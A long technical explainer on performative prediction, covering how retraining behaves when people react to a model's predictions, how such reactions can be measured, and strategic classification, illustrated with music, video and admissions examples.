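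When P_t keeps changing, there is a different stable predictor at each time, and the best that retraining can do is follow it. Lee and Zrnic measure how well it does so by the sum of PR_t(θ_t) − PR_t(θ_t^PS) over time, which they call performative stability regret. It is at most

C/(1 − κ) · (‖θ_1 − θ_1^PS‖ + Σ_t ‖θ_t^PS − θ_{t+1}^PS‖), with κ = (1 − a_min) εL/m

where C limits how quickly the performative risk changes with the predictor. The sum on the right is the path length, the total distance that the stable predictor moves. If the stable predictor moves at a steady rate, the bound grows in proportion to time and the average error need not shrink, as with steady drift in a dueling bandit. Low regret here only means staying about as good as the stable predictor, which may itself be a bad one.

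Lee and Zrnic tested this in a simulation based on credit records for 30,000 people, in which one group of applicants changed some of their features to get a better score and a second group didn't react. Retraining did better when the second group's share of the data remained large if that group stayed the same, but when the share fell quickly if the group's average features jumped at random each round. By analogy, feedback from people who never see a system's recommendations could steady its predictor, but only if their behaviour is fairly constant. The researchers chose the formula for the applicants' reactions, so the simulation illustrates the theory but doesn't show how strongly real people react.

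### People who react slowly or remember earlier versions

D(θ) describes people who respond at once and forget every earlier predictor. Neither is realistic for a music service, whose listeners may need weeks to notice a change and may keep habits they formed under an old version. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the predictor:

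d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t)

In one of their examples, several groups learn about changes at different speeds, so one group responds to the current predictor, another to the previous one, and so on. In another, a fixed share of the population's behaviour catches up with the current predictor each round.

Slow reactions don't necessarily change where retraining ends up. In the click example, if a quarter of visitors adjust to the current prediction each round while the rest carry on as before, the distance to 1/3 shrinks to 85% of its previous size each round instead of 40%, but the prediction still reaches 1/3. Slowness can even help when people react against predictions. If each extra predicted minute reduced watch time by 1.2 minutes, immediate reactions would make the predictions swing further every round. If only a quarter of viewers adjusted at a time, the error would shrink to 0.75 − 0.25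 × 1.2 = 45% of its previous size each round, with no swings. Slowness doesn't have this stabilizing effect when reactions reinforce predictions. If each extra predicted minute instead increased watch time by 1.2 minutes, the error would still grow by 5% each round with a quarter of viewers adjusting at a time.

Memory is more harmful when its effects build up. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the outcome each round is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome and θ is the prediction. Retraining with squared loss sets θ equal to d, so the difference between successive predictors is multiplied by 2ε each round. Retraining converges only if ε is below 1/2, whereas without memory it would converge for ε below 1. With ε = 0.6, raising the prediction by one unit raises the next outcome by 0.6, but keeping it there would eventually raise the outcome by 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5. A short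 experiment would therefore wrongly suggest that retraining is safe.

Brown and colleagues proved that ordinary retraining still converges if the loss is well behaved and both kinds of influence are weak enough. They also studied a delayed version, in which the developer waits until people's behaviour has nearly settled before retraining. In the example with several groups, the two versions take a similar number of rounds, but the delayed one retrains less often. Waiting makes the data easier to interpret, but it leaves an outdated predictor in use for longer. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Zou and Ying (2021) look for the predictor that is optimal in the long run by estimating people's eventual reaction without waiting for it.

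### When reactions are strong or abrupt

In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the usual assumptions limiting a model's influence "patently false in practice". People's outcomes can jump when a prediction crosses a threshold. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), they give the example of Wisconsin schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff can get extra help, and graduation rates jump at the cutoff. A feed that shows only the ten highest-scoring posts also has a cutoff.

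The listeners who use likes to get more jazz could produce the same problem. Suppose they like every jazz track while the service predicts a like rate below 50%, and none once the prediction reaches 50%. If the service starts by predicting 0, listeners like every track, so it retrains to predict 1. They then like none, so it retrains to predict 0, and the cycle repeats forever. Perdomo and colleagues use the same mathematical example to show that a stable predictor may not exist.

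Even when a stable predictor exists, it can be very hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that the general problem becomes as hard as finding Nash equilibria in games almost as soon as εL/m exceeds 1, even with a quadratic loss and linear reactions. Computer scientists think it unlikely that such problems have an efficient algorithm. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, the number of rounds any retraining method needs grows exponentially. These results concern the hardest cases with many parameters, so a particular service may have an easier problem.

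Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by giving up on a single predictor. They let the developer choose at random from a collection μ of predictors, and call the collection stable if

E_{θ∼μ} E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ) ≤ min_{θ′} E_{θ∼μ} E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ′)

In other words, no single predictor would have fitted the data from the whole collection better. They prove that the versions produced by any "no-regret" algorithm form such a collection, up to an error that shrinks with time. A no-regret algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best fixed predictor in hindsight, even if an opponent chooses the data after seeing each version. Such an opponent could produce any data that people's reactions could, so the guarantee holds however people react, even if they remember every earlier version.

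For the jazz listeners, retraining on the whole history instead of the latest round stops the cycle. The predictions become 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching 0.5. A short sliding window would bring the cycle back. Old data were a problem when preferences drifted for outside reasons, but here they keep the service from overreacting to people's latest response.

The result applies to the Bradley-Terry loss if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, but not to training a neural network. The guarantee is also fairly weak, because it ensures only low static regret on data that the collection itself produced. Like a single stable predictor, such a collection can still have the highest performative risk.

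### Strong feedback around a stable signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, also allows strong feedback, but assumes that some part of people's behaviour doesn't depend on the predictor. For an input x and a deployed prediction f(x), the average feedback is

E[y|x] = α f*(x) + β f(x)

where f* is the stable signal, such as the quality of a video, α is its strength, and β is the strength of the feedback from predictions. The developer trains with squared loss plus a penalty, δ f(x)², on large predictions. Each round of retraining then gives

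f′ = (α f* + β f) / (1 + δ)

If |β| < 1 + δ, the predictions converge to α f* / (1 + δ − β). This is the stable signal multiplied by a constant, so it ranks videos correctly even if β is much larger than α. This holds however the mix of videos changes between rounds, as long as no video disappears, because the best prediction for each video doesn't depend on how often people see it.

Suppose two videos have stable signals of 1 and 2 minutes, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes of actual watching. Without a penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of δ = 3, they settle at 0.4 and 0.8 minutes, while people actually watch for 1.6 and 3.2 minutes. The predictions rank the videos correctly, which would be enough for a list of recommendations, but each is only a quarter of the actual watch time. RLHF also depends on the size of score differences, because training balances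 them against a penalty for moving the policy away from the starting model, so a developer would have to rescale such scores first.

Hardt shows that log loss leads to the same kind of recursion, without a penalty, if predictions shift the log-odds of the feedback linearly. The Bradley-Terry model uses log-odds, so the idea could also apply to comparisons.

Hardt also applies it to language models trained partly on text from their predecessors, with human text as the stable signal. If 5% of each new training set is human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's difference from human text halves about every 14 rounds. If developers instead keep all earlier data and add new text in the same proportions, the difference shrinks roughly as t^(−0.05), so the total number of rounds must grow about a millionfold for each halving. Keeping all earlier data damped the jazz listeners'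 cycle, but when a model's output reinforces itself, the old data preserve its early mistakes.

### Ranking songs when feedback is uneven

In practice β will probably differ between items. A famous song may get the same response wherever it appears, while an unknown one depends on a prominent position. Hardt's recursion still works separately for each item, and converges to

f_δ(x) = s(x) / (1 + δ − β(x))

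where s(x) is the item's stable signal, including its strength. But the items no longer share the same multiplier, so the order can be wrong. Suppose song A has a stable signal of 1 and no feedback, while song B has a stable signal of 0.9 and β = 0.5.

| Penalty δ | Song A | Song B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.800 | B |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.257 | B |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | Tie |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.095 | A |

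Retraining converges in every row, but it ranks the songs correctly only if δ is above 4. The required penalty depends on how close the stable signals are. If song B's signal were 0.99, δ would have to exceed 49. A developer can't find the right value from the predictions, because they converge just as smoothly on the wrong order. Measuring β for each song would solve the problem in this model, since the developer could then calculate s(x) directly.

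Anagnostides and colleagues warn that adding regularisation just to make retraining converge may remove the meaningful equilibria. In Hardt's model with equal feedback, the regularisation penalty doesn't do this, because it only rescales the answer. With uneven feedback, the penalty changes more than the answer's scale, and here the change happens to improve the answer.

Hardt's second remedy, for services that care only about order, is to rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. With equal positive feedback, this recovers the direction of the stable signal from almost any starting point, however strong the feedback is. It doesn't correct the order of songs A and B. If both count equally towards the overall size, their raw predictions settle at 1 and about 1.49, which puts B first. Hardt's version for uneven feedback requires the feedback to leave the direction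 of the stable signal unchanged, but the feedback for these two songs changes it.

The penalty also has a more basic limitation. It makes predictions smaller, which reduces their influence only if people's reactions depend on the size of the prediction. Many services use only the order. Suppose the service puts the higher-scoring song first, and first place adds 0.5 to a song's feedback, which is otherwise 1 for A and 0.9 for B. If B starts in first place, its feedback is 1.4 against A's 1, so it stays there. If A starts in first place, it stays there instead, with 1.5 against 0.9. The penalty divides both scores by the same number, so it doesn't change their order. Hardt concludes that if a click depends 90% on the ranking and 10% on quality, repeated training will eventually settle on quality. That follows when influence is proportional to the score, but with a fixed bonus for first place,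 the outcome can depend on which song started there.

### Do preferences contain a stable signal?

Some kinds of feedback plausibly contain a signal that stays stable when the system changes. Whether a chatbot's sum is correct doesn't depend on the reward predictor, and users who check the answer will tend to reward correct ones under any version of the system. It is less clear that any part of people's tastes is unaffected by the system.

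Suppose a listener comes to enjoy jazz because the service keeps playing it. In Hardt's equation, β f includes both this growth in enjoyment and any extra likes that jazz gets merely from being easy to find. A heavy penalty reduces the influence of both, so the service ranks jazz by how much the listener would have liked it without the service's influence. This improves the ranking if the extra likes came only from jazz being easy to find, but it underrates jazz if the listener has grown fonder of it. As with steering, we can't tell from likes alone which has happened.

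Taste can also accumulate, so the signal in one month depends on what the service played in earlier months. Hardt allows the stable signal to vary with time, and shows that with enough regularisation the effect of the starting predictor still fades as retraining continues. But the proof compares two predictors under the same sequence of signals. If earlier recommendations shaped people's tastes, two services that started with different predictors would face different tastes, and their predictors need not converge to each other.

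A stable signal doesn't necessarily measure what people value. An eye-catching thumbnail may attract clicks under every version of a feed. The users of Meta's chatbot who left a heart to say goodbye might have done so whatever the predictor had learned. Retraining would keep these patterns along with real preferences, because it separates feedback by whether it depends on the predictor, not by whether it reflects enjoyment.

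A company could look for a stable signal by showing some people items at random, which removes the effect of the current ranking. But people still bring their beliefs about the algorithm, as participants did in Cen and colleagues' music experiment, and any tastes they acquired from earlier recommendations.

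## Can the reaction be measured and planned for?

The service that put song B ahead of song A could have ranked them correctly if it had known how much of each song's feedback came from the service's predictions. Logs from one deployed predictor don't contain that information. Suppose the service predicts that people will listen to a song for 2 minutes, and they do. In Hardt's model, average feedback is a stable part, s, plus β times the prediction. Both s = 2 with β = 0 and s = 1 with β = 0.5 fit this result, and more data from the same predictor would still fit both.

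### Separating a reaction from ordinary drift

Comparing logs from before and after an update isn't enough to establish how people reacted to it, because other things change in the meantime. Barboza (2026) points out in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that most definitions of drift refer only to a change in P(x, y) and don't identify which part of the process behind the data changed. In Barboza's simulations, changes with different causes produced different patterns of shift. The pattern can therefore be a clue to the cause, but a song may spread in much the same way whether the service or a film made it popular.

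A service can measure the reaction by keeping a random group of listeners on the old version. Suppose the like rate rises from 30% to 45% among listeners who get an update, but only from 30% to 38% in the group without it. Then 8 points of the rise would have happened anyway, and the other 7 are a reaction to the update. Running several versions at once also shows how the reaction grows with the size of the change, which a single comparison can't show.

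These comparisons assume that one listener's version doesn't affect another listener. If people share playlists, or if musicians start writing shorter songs because the new version favours them, the holdout group partly experiences the update too, and the difference between the groups understates the reaction. Even a perfect experiment only measures how the update changed the likes. The 7 points could come from listeners who enjoy the music more or from listeners who are steering.

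Sometimes a cutoff in the logs can replace an experiment. A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it, which should be nearly alike in other respects. *Performative Power* (2022) draws on a study by Narayanan and Kalyanam that applied this design to search advertising, and reports that an ad in the top slot got 0.0048 more clicks per display than one in the second slot, an increase of 21%. The method works only near the cutoff, so it doesn't show what would happen to an ad that moved up from the bottom of the page.

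### Measuring feedback from two retrainings

Hardt gives a way to calculate β from three consecutive predictors, without an experiment. With a penalty δ on large predictions, each retraining changes the prediction for an item from f_t to (s + βf_t)/(1 + δ). Subtracting one round from the next removes s, which leaves

β = (1 + δ)(f₂ − f₁)/(f₁ − f₀) and s = (1 + δ)f₁ − βf₀

For song B, whose true values are s = 0.9 and β = 0.5, successive predictions without a penalty might be 1, 1.4 and 1.6. The second increase is half the first, so β = 0.5 and s = 1.4 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. For song A, the predictions might be 0.5, 1 and 1, which gives β = 0 and s = 1. The service can now put A first, whereas retraining alone did so only with a heavy penalty.

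The formula is sensitive to noise because it divides one small difference by another. If sampling error raised song B's last prediction from 1.6 to 1.7, the estimate of β would be 0.75 and the estimate of s would be 0.65. If all the items share the same β, the developer can pool them by multiplying each item's two changes together, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared first changes.

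Hardt notes that a developer could stop after two retrainings and jump directly to the stable point, s/(1 − β). This makes sense only if β is below 1. With s = 1 and β = 1.5, the formula gives a stable prediction of −2 minutes. This solves the equations, but listening time can't be negative, so the developer would do better to rank songs by s.

The calculation also requires s and β to stay the same from round to round. Suppose people don't react to predictions, but a song is slowly becoming more popular, so its predictions run 2.0, 2.1, 2.2. Because the two changes are equal, the formula gives β = 1 and s = 0.1. It attributes almost all of the song's popularity to the service, which contributed nothing. Another round at 2.3 would fit these estimates too, so it wouldn't reveal the error. Hardt shows that when the environment drifts, the ratio of changes isolates β only with further assumptions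 about how s and β change.

Deploying two predictors in the same round avoids this problem. If a random half of listeners get a version that predicts 2 minutes and the rest get one that predicts 3, the two groups' average listening times differ by β × (3 − 2), whatever s is that week.

### Testing for reactions on a live system

A developer may not know whether people react to the system at all. Ordinary drift detectors respond to any change in the data, whatever caused it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test called CheckerBoard that uses artificial predictions. It divides inputs into groups by the value of one feature, predicts class 1 for some groups and class 0 for the others, and swaps the predictions after a set number of inputs. If a prediction attracts more inputs like the ones that received it, a group should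 grow faster under one prediction than under the other. Drift from other causes is unlikely to reverse direction with every swap, unless the swaps happen to match a cycle such as weekdays and weekends.

The researchers tested this mostly on simulated streams of 100,000 inputs. Longer periods between swaps made detection more likely, because feedback had more time to build up. When there was no reaction, the test gave a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the settings. They consider this promising, but the significance threshold was 1%, so a user of the test would expect far fewer false alarms than 20%. Detection became less likely when they sent more of the inputs to a normal model. A company that wants to protect most of its users from artificial predictions is therefore less likely to detect a reaction.

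Knowing how large a reaction is can matter more than knowing that it exists. Performative power measures how far a platform could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm:

power = max over alternatives a of the average, over people, of E|z(current) − z(a)|

where z is the outcome of interest, such as whether someone clicks on a given result. An experiment that tries only a few alternatives gives a lower bound, because an untested one might have a larger effect.

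*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the reaction to online search rankings without help from the search companies. The researchers built a browser extension, Powermeter, that randomly rearranged the results of each search before the person saw them. It collected about 57,000 clicks from 85 people between September 2023 and January 2024, nearly all on Google. The researchers discarded data from each person's first four days, when people were most likely to be conscious of taking part.

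| Change to the results page | Effect on clicks on Google's original top result |
|---|---|
| Swap it with the second result | From 43% of searches to 24% |
| Swap it with the third result | Down 27 points, more than half |
| Swap it with the second and add ads and shopping boxes | Down 66% |

The last row covers only searches that normally show a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The participants were acquaintances and other trusted contacts rather than a random sample, but the European Commission had found an effect of similar size for a two-position drop in the United Kingdom.

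In every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks. If a ranking system were trained only on clicks, its data could therefore support whichever order it was already using, much as the order of the two songs depended on which started first. The clicks still showed some sign of a stable signal, because Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did there.

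The experiment measures people's immediate reaction to position. Each search got its own random arrangement, and the analysis assumes that one search doesn't affect behaviour in the next. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept the changes small partly to make that assumption plausible. This design can't measure adaptation that takes weeks, such as a person learning to scroll past the first result. To measure that, a company would have to keep each person on one version for a long time.

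### Following the full slope of the risk

Once a developer knows how people react, it is possible to look for the performatively optimal predictor instead of waiting for retraining to settle. Take the video site whose visitors click with probability 0.2 + 0.4θ when it predicts θ. The slope of its performative risk has two parts:

slope = (1.2θ − 0.4) + (0.4 − 0.8θ) = 0.4θ

The first bracket is how the loss would change if the data stayed the same, and ordinary training accounts only for this. The second is the effect of the change in clicks. At the stable prediction of 1/3, the first bracket is zero, so retraining stops there. The second bracket is 0.13, so a lower prediction would reduce the risk.

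*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) estimates both parts with a method called performative gradient descent. The developer must know the general form of the data distribution, such as a bell curve with an unknown mean, and be able to estimate its parameters from a sample. The method then compares these estimates across past deployments to estimate how they change with θ. For the video site, a prediction of 0.8 produced a click rate of 0.52, and a prediction of 0.52 produced a click rate of 0.408. The estimated reaction is (0.52 − 0.408)/(0.8 − 0.52) = 0.4, which is correct.

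For a predictor with p parameters, the method needs to compare at least p earlier deployments with the current one. That is feasible with a few parameters but not for a language model with billions. Outside drift also biases the comparison, as it does in Hardt's formula. If an unrelated event had raised the second click rate by 5 points, the estimate would have been 0.22 instead of 0.4.

*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each observation is Z = φ(U; θ), where U is what the person would have done without the predictor and φ is the change that the predictor causes. The developer has to know φ but not the distribution of U. Knowing φ can also make the estimated slope much less noisy. In the paper's example with bell-curve data and squared loss, the variance of Izzo and colleagues' kind of estimator grows with the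 square of the number of dimensions, while the variance of the new estimator doesn't grow. At 100 dimensions, with the predictor already at the average of the data, the new estimator has about 1/2,650 of the older one's variance, or 1/51 if the older one uses the best available correction.

But φ has to be estimated. The two-stage method in *Outside the Echo Chamber* first deploys randomly chosen models to estimate the reaction, then minimises the estimated risk without further deployments. It assumes that the data shift linearly with the predictor's parameters θ, so that Z = U + μθ. With unlimited samples, two well-separated deployments could identify μ for a predictor with one parameter, while a predictor with p parameters would need at least p + 1 deployments.

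*Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2025) needs a less specific formula. It assumes that people react by choosing among a few actions, and that the predictor affects the data only by changing which actions they choose. The developer then only has to learn how many people choose each action under each of several deployed models. For a music service, the actions might be "rate songs often" and "rarely rate songs". The method would fail if the service changed what frequent raters like, because the data that follow that action would change.

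### Searching without a formula for the reaction

Zeroth-order search makes the fewest assumptions. The developer deploys two slightly different predictors, measures the loss of each, and moves towards the better one. For the video site, the risk is 0.272 at a prediction of 0.6 and 0.232 at 0.4, so the estimated slope at 0.5 is 0.04/0.2 = 0.2, which matches the formula. But each pair of deployments gives the slope in only one direction, and a predictor with many parameters can move in many directions. Bracale and colleagues report that this approach often converges slowly and scales badly with the number of parameters.

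It also wastes information. A deployment produces a full sample of people's behaviour, and the developer can calculate how any other predictor would have scored on that sample. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, use this to rule out predictors without deploying them. Suppose the data change by at most ε per unit change in the predictor, and the loss by at most K per unit change in the data. The risk of an untested predictor θ′ then differs from its loss on the data from θ by at most

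Kε ‖θ − θ′‖

For the video site, K = 1 and ε = 0.4. After deploying 1/3, the developer calculates that a prediction of 0.9 would have a loss of 0.543 on the existing data. Visitors' reaction to the new prediction could lower that loss by at most 0.4 × 0.567 = 0.227, so the risk at 0.9 is at least 0.316, worse than the current 0.222. With enough data, this one deployment rules out every prediction above 0.73. The developer would still have a reason to try 0, because its risk could be as low as 0.2.

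If people don't react at all, one deployment is enough apart from sampling noise, whereas an ordinary bandit algorithm would still have to explore. If they do react, the number of deployments can grow very quickly. After T deployments, the remaining error is at most of the order of

T^(−1/(d+2)) (Kε)^(d/(d+2))

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d measures how many dimensions' worth of nearly optimal predictors there are, and is at most about the number of parameters. Halving this bound takes 8 times as many deployments if d = 1, and 4,096 times as many if d = 10. The method doesn't need a convex loss, but it does need a limit on ε. A reaction that jumps at a threshold, like those of the listeners who stopped liking jazz once the prediction reached 50%, has no such limit.

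### Predicting the shift before deployment

Demirel, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adjusting Pretrained Backbones for Performativity*, reduce the problem to something that a large neural network can handle. They leave the network alone and add a small module that predicts how a deployment will change the mix of labels. The module needs a statistic that determines the shift, such as the model's accuracy on each class, and learns from data that followed a few earlier deployments. For each class, it then multiplies the network's probability by

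predicted share of the class / its share in the original training data

Suppose a chatbot's predictor was trained on data in which 10% of responses got a heart, and the module predicts that the next version will raise this to 20%. For a response with an estimated 30% chance of a heart, the weight for a heart is 0.3 × 0.2/0.1 = 0.6, and the weight for no heart is 0.7 × 0.8/0.9 = 0.62. The corrected chance of a heart is therefore 0.6/(0.6 + 0.62), or 49%.

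This correction is right under label shift, where the share of each label changes but the inputs with a given label look the same as before. In the example, more responses would get hearts, but they would have to be the same sort of responses as before. That may not be true if users start giving hearts to answers they used to ignore. With only two labels, the correction multiplies every response's odds by the same factor, so it improves the probabilities without changing the ranking.

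Demirel and colleagues tested the module on image and language tasks, using new data they chose to be hard for the previous model. The module reduced the loss of accuracy after deployment and helped identify which of several candidate models would perform best under the shift. The researchers specified both the shift and the statistic behind it, so the results don't show that a developer could find the right statistic for real people.

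| Method | What the developer must know | Deployments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step formula | That the reaction is linear and nothing else drifts | Two predictors in a row, then a third fit |
| Performative gradient descent | The form of the data distribution | More than one per parameter, then one per step |
| Two-stage estimation | The form of the reaction | Enough varied ones to fit it, at least p + 1 if linear |
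| Confidence bounds | Limits on the reaction and the loss | Few if d is small, but growing exponentially with d |
| Zeroth-order search | Very little, apart from smoothness | Two per direction, at every step |
| Label-shift module | A statistic that determines the shift | A few earlier ones |

For a reward predictor based on a language model, the methods that could work with few deployments all require the developer to describe people's reaction with a few numbers. For example, a developer might measure how a song's position affects its likes and ignore the effect of each network weight. The accuracy of the estimate is limited by how well those few numbers describe the reaction.

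### When the system makes a series of decisions

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can change the situation. For example, playing jazz now might put a listener in the mood for more. The agent can learn this effect because the same action in the same situation always has the same chance of leading to each possible next situation. In performative reinforcement learning, those chances and the rewards also depend on the whole deployed policy. Listeners who realise that a service is promoting jazz might skip a track they would otherwise have enjoyed.

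Write V(π, π′) for the total reward that policy π earns from people who have reacted to policy π′. Rewards further in the future count for less. Retraining takes the current reaction as fixed and looks for

π_{t+1} = argmax_π V(π, π_t)

while the optimal policy maximises V(π, π), its reward after people have reacted to it. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, explain that earlier methods aimed only for a stable policy, which can fall short of the optimal one by an amount that further training doesn't reduce.

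Chen and Huang's method uses zeroth-order search, which estimates the slope of the reward by making small changes to the policy and measuring their effects. It then finds the policy that would be best if reward kept changing at that slope, and moves part of the way towards it. The method keeps every action's probability above a small minimum, because the slope can grow without limit as a probability approaches zero. Chen and Huang prove that the method gets close to the optimal policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the precision required. They describe this as the first such result. In their experiments, the method found better policies than the retraining methods did.

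The proof relies on a bonus, of strength λ, for keeping the policy random. The bonus has to be strong enough to outweigh people's reactions, and this condition is very demanding. In a problem with ten situations and two actions, where each step's reward counts for 90% of the previous one's, the transition probabilities must change by less than about two millionths per unit change in the policy, even if the system visits all ten situations equally often. The method may still work when people react more strongly, but the proof no longer guarantees it. The bonus is also part of the total that the policy maximises, so a strong bonus makes the problem easier partly by changing the goal.

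### The cost of trying things on people

These methods all learn about reactions by causing them, except for those that use existing logs. CheckerBoard gives some people predictions based on a pattern in one feature instead of a trained model's best estimate, and two-stage estimation deploys models at random. During the Google Shopping case, the European Commission's experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because the changes made the results worse for users. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided this by making smaller changes with volunteers, who gave no sign of noticing them.

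One reply is that ordinary retraining also exposes people to untested predictors, usually all users at once. A randomised trial on 1% of users affects fewer people and produces better evidence. Jagadeesan and colleagues' bounds can reduce the harm further by ruling out inaccurate predictors in advance, but they would not rule out an accurate predictor that makes people miserable. Small trials also miss reactions that need a large audience, such as musicians changing how they write songs. Habits that people form during a trial may outlast it.

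Another objection is that planning for the reaction creates an incentive to influence people more. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) studies predictions of a yes-or-no outcome, scored by squared error. As with the video site, a developer who plans for the reaction can reduce that error by making people easier to predict, here by pushing them towards agreement.

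Suppose 60% of people would say yes without any influence, and the outcome moves 30% of the way towards the prediction. A naive developer predicts 60%, and 60% say yes. A developer who minimises performative risk predicts 67.5%, which raises the share to 62.25%. This reduces the loss from 0.240 to 0.238, but makes the prediction of the average less accurate and changes people's behaviour. If the outcome moved halfway towards the prediction, the developer would minimise performative risk by predicting 100%, and 80% would say yes.

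The result depends on the direction of the reaction. If people instead move away from predictions with the same strength, ignoring the reaction has the larger side effect, because the naive prediction reduces the share who say yes from 60% to 54%, while the planned one reduces it only to 55.7%. Tsoy and colleagues also show that when people follow predictions, there is a prediction that is accurate on average and doesn't move anyone. In this example, it is 60%. A developer who has measured the reaction can choose that prediction and accept the slightly higher loss, or add a penalty for changing people's behaviour.

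### How much can a system learn from people it has changed?

Reactions also limit what a developer can learn from a trial. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation company that tests a model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers behave as predicted, which makes the model look accurate, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite.

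As a simple example, suppose 60% of people in a trial like a recommendation, and the prediction changed the response of 10% of participants. If they all switched from dislike to like, only 50% would have liked it without the prediction. If the prediction makes 10% of the wider population switch from like to dislike, only 40% of that population will like it. The trial's estimate would be 20 points too high, and recruiting more participants wouldn't fix this. If the prediction changed only 1% of responses, the largest possible gap would be 2 points.

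Rodemann and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for much more general predictors, and conclude that "the more a model affects data, the less it can learn from it". They illustrate this with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. A job centre that uses predictions to decide who gets training helps more people find work if it trains more of them, but its model's accuracy is then less strongly guaranteed when other job centres adopt it.

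The theory assumes little beyond continuity about how people react, so its bounds cover the worst case. A developer who has run a randomised trial in several cities could rule out people in one city doing the opposite of people in another. Rodemann and colleagues also show that retraining on the changed sample can sometimes improve the guarantee. But the bounds depend on the share of people in the sample who reacted. A navigation company can see when drivers leave their usual route, but a music service can't see which listeners would have pressed "like" anyway, so it would need a holdout group to estimate that share.

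## What can be learned from people who act strategically?

Instead of measuring people's reactions, a developer can try to predict them from what people want and how much it costs them to change. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game. The developer publishes a classifier f that gives each person +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). A person with features x can then change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and makes the choice with the highest value of

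f(x′) − c(x, x′)

This choice is called the best response. Acceptance raises f from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, so people change their features only if the change needed for acceptance costs less than 2. The developer wants f to give the right answer for each person's original features. Anagnostides and colleagues treat this setting as a special case of performative prediction, in which the distribution map follows from people's costs.

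### A cutoff that allows for gaming

Children from homes with more books tend to do better at school. Hardt and colleagues point out that if a school used this fact for admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

Suppose a school's applicants have between 0 and 200 books at home, spread evenly, and a student does well only if the home started with more than 100. At a cost of 0.04 per book, a family will buy up to 49 more to get in. With a cutoff of 100, every family that started with more than 50 books gets a place. The school is wrong about the quarter of applicants who started with 50 to 100 books, so it is 75% accurate. With a cutoff of 150, only families that started with more than 100 books get a place, and every decision is correct.

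Ordinary retraining would not find this cutoff, even if the school could see how rejected applicants turned out. Families that buy books buy just enough to reach the cutoff. At a cutoff of 100, nearly all of the students reporting 100 books do badly, so the school raises the cutoff to 101. Those families then buy enough to reach 101, and the school raises the cutoff again. The increases stop at about 125, where half of the students reporting that many books do well. Accuracy is then 87.5%.

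However, the higher cutoff hurts families that started with 100 to 150 books. They already deserved a place, but now have to buy an average of 25 unread books, which uses up half the value of admission.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding such a cutoff from data collected before anyone reacts. It works when the cost is "separable", meaning it depends only on the difference between a score for the new features and a score for the old ones, and is never negative. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard. They tested the algorithm on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using their own model of what it costs spammers to change a message. Its classifier was more accurate than a standard one, even when there was little gaming and the cost model was inaccurate.

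### Gaming and improvement cause different shifts

Buying books without reading them is gaming, because it changes the features but not how well the student does. Taking lessons is improvement if the student learns from them. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows that gaming can cause concept shift and improvement can cause covariate shift, though one might expect the reverse because gaming changes only the features.

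With a cutoff of 110, every family with 61 to 109 books buys enough to reach 110. Students with 110 books used to do well every time, but now only a fifth of them do. The relation between books and results has changed, although no student has. In general, if f is the published classifier, the results of people who report x′ are an average over everyone who moved there:

P_f(y|x′) = Σ p(x) P(y|x) / p_f(x′), summing over every x whose best response is x′

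Now suppose that lessons help, so that 60% of students with 10 hours of lessons do well and 80% of those with 20 hours do. A student who goes from 10 hours to 20 to get admitted then also has an 80% chance of doing well. More students take 20 hours, but the relation between hours and results stays the same. This is covariate shift, which importance weights can correct.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld's proof requires the unrecorded causes of success to be independent of the recorded ones. If the students who used to take 20 hours were also more motivated, students who newly take 20 hours will succeed less than 80% of the time, and the relation between hours and success will change.

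*Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) studies workers who acquire a skill and then do better on an employer's test. Suppose 80% of skilled workers and 30% of unskilled workers pass. If half of all workers are skilled, a worker who passes has a 73% chance of being skilled. If the employer's hiring policy raises the skilled share to 80%, that chance rises to 91%. This is label shift, so a correction like that of Demirel and colleagues would work here.

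| What people change | Outcome | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| A feature that only correlates with the outcome | Same | P(x) and P(y\|x) both change |
| A feature that causes the outcome, independent of other causes | Different | Only P(x) changes |
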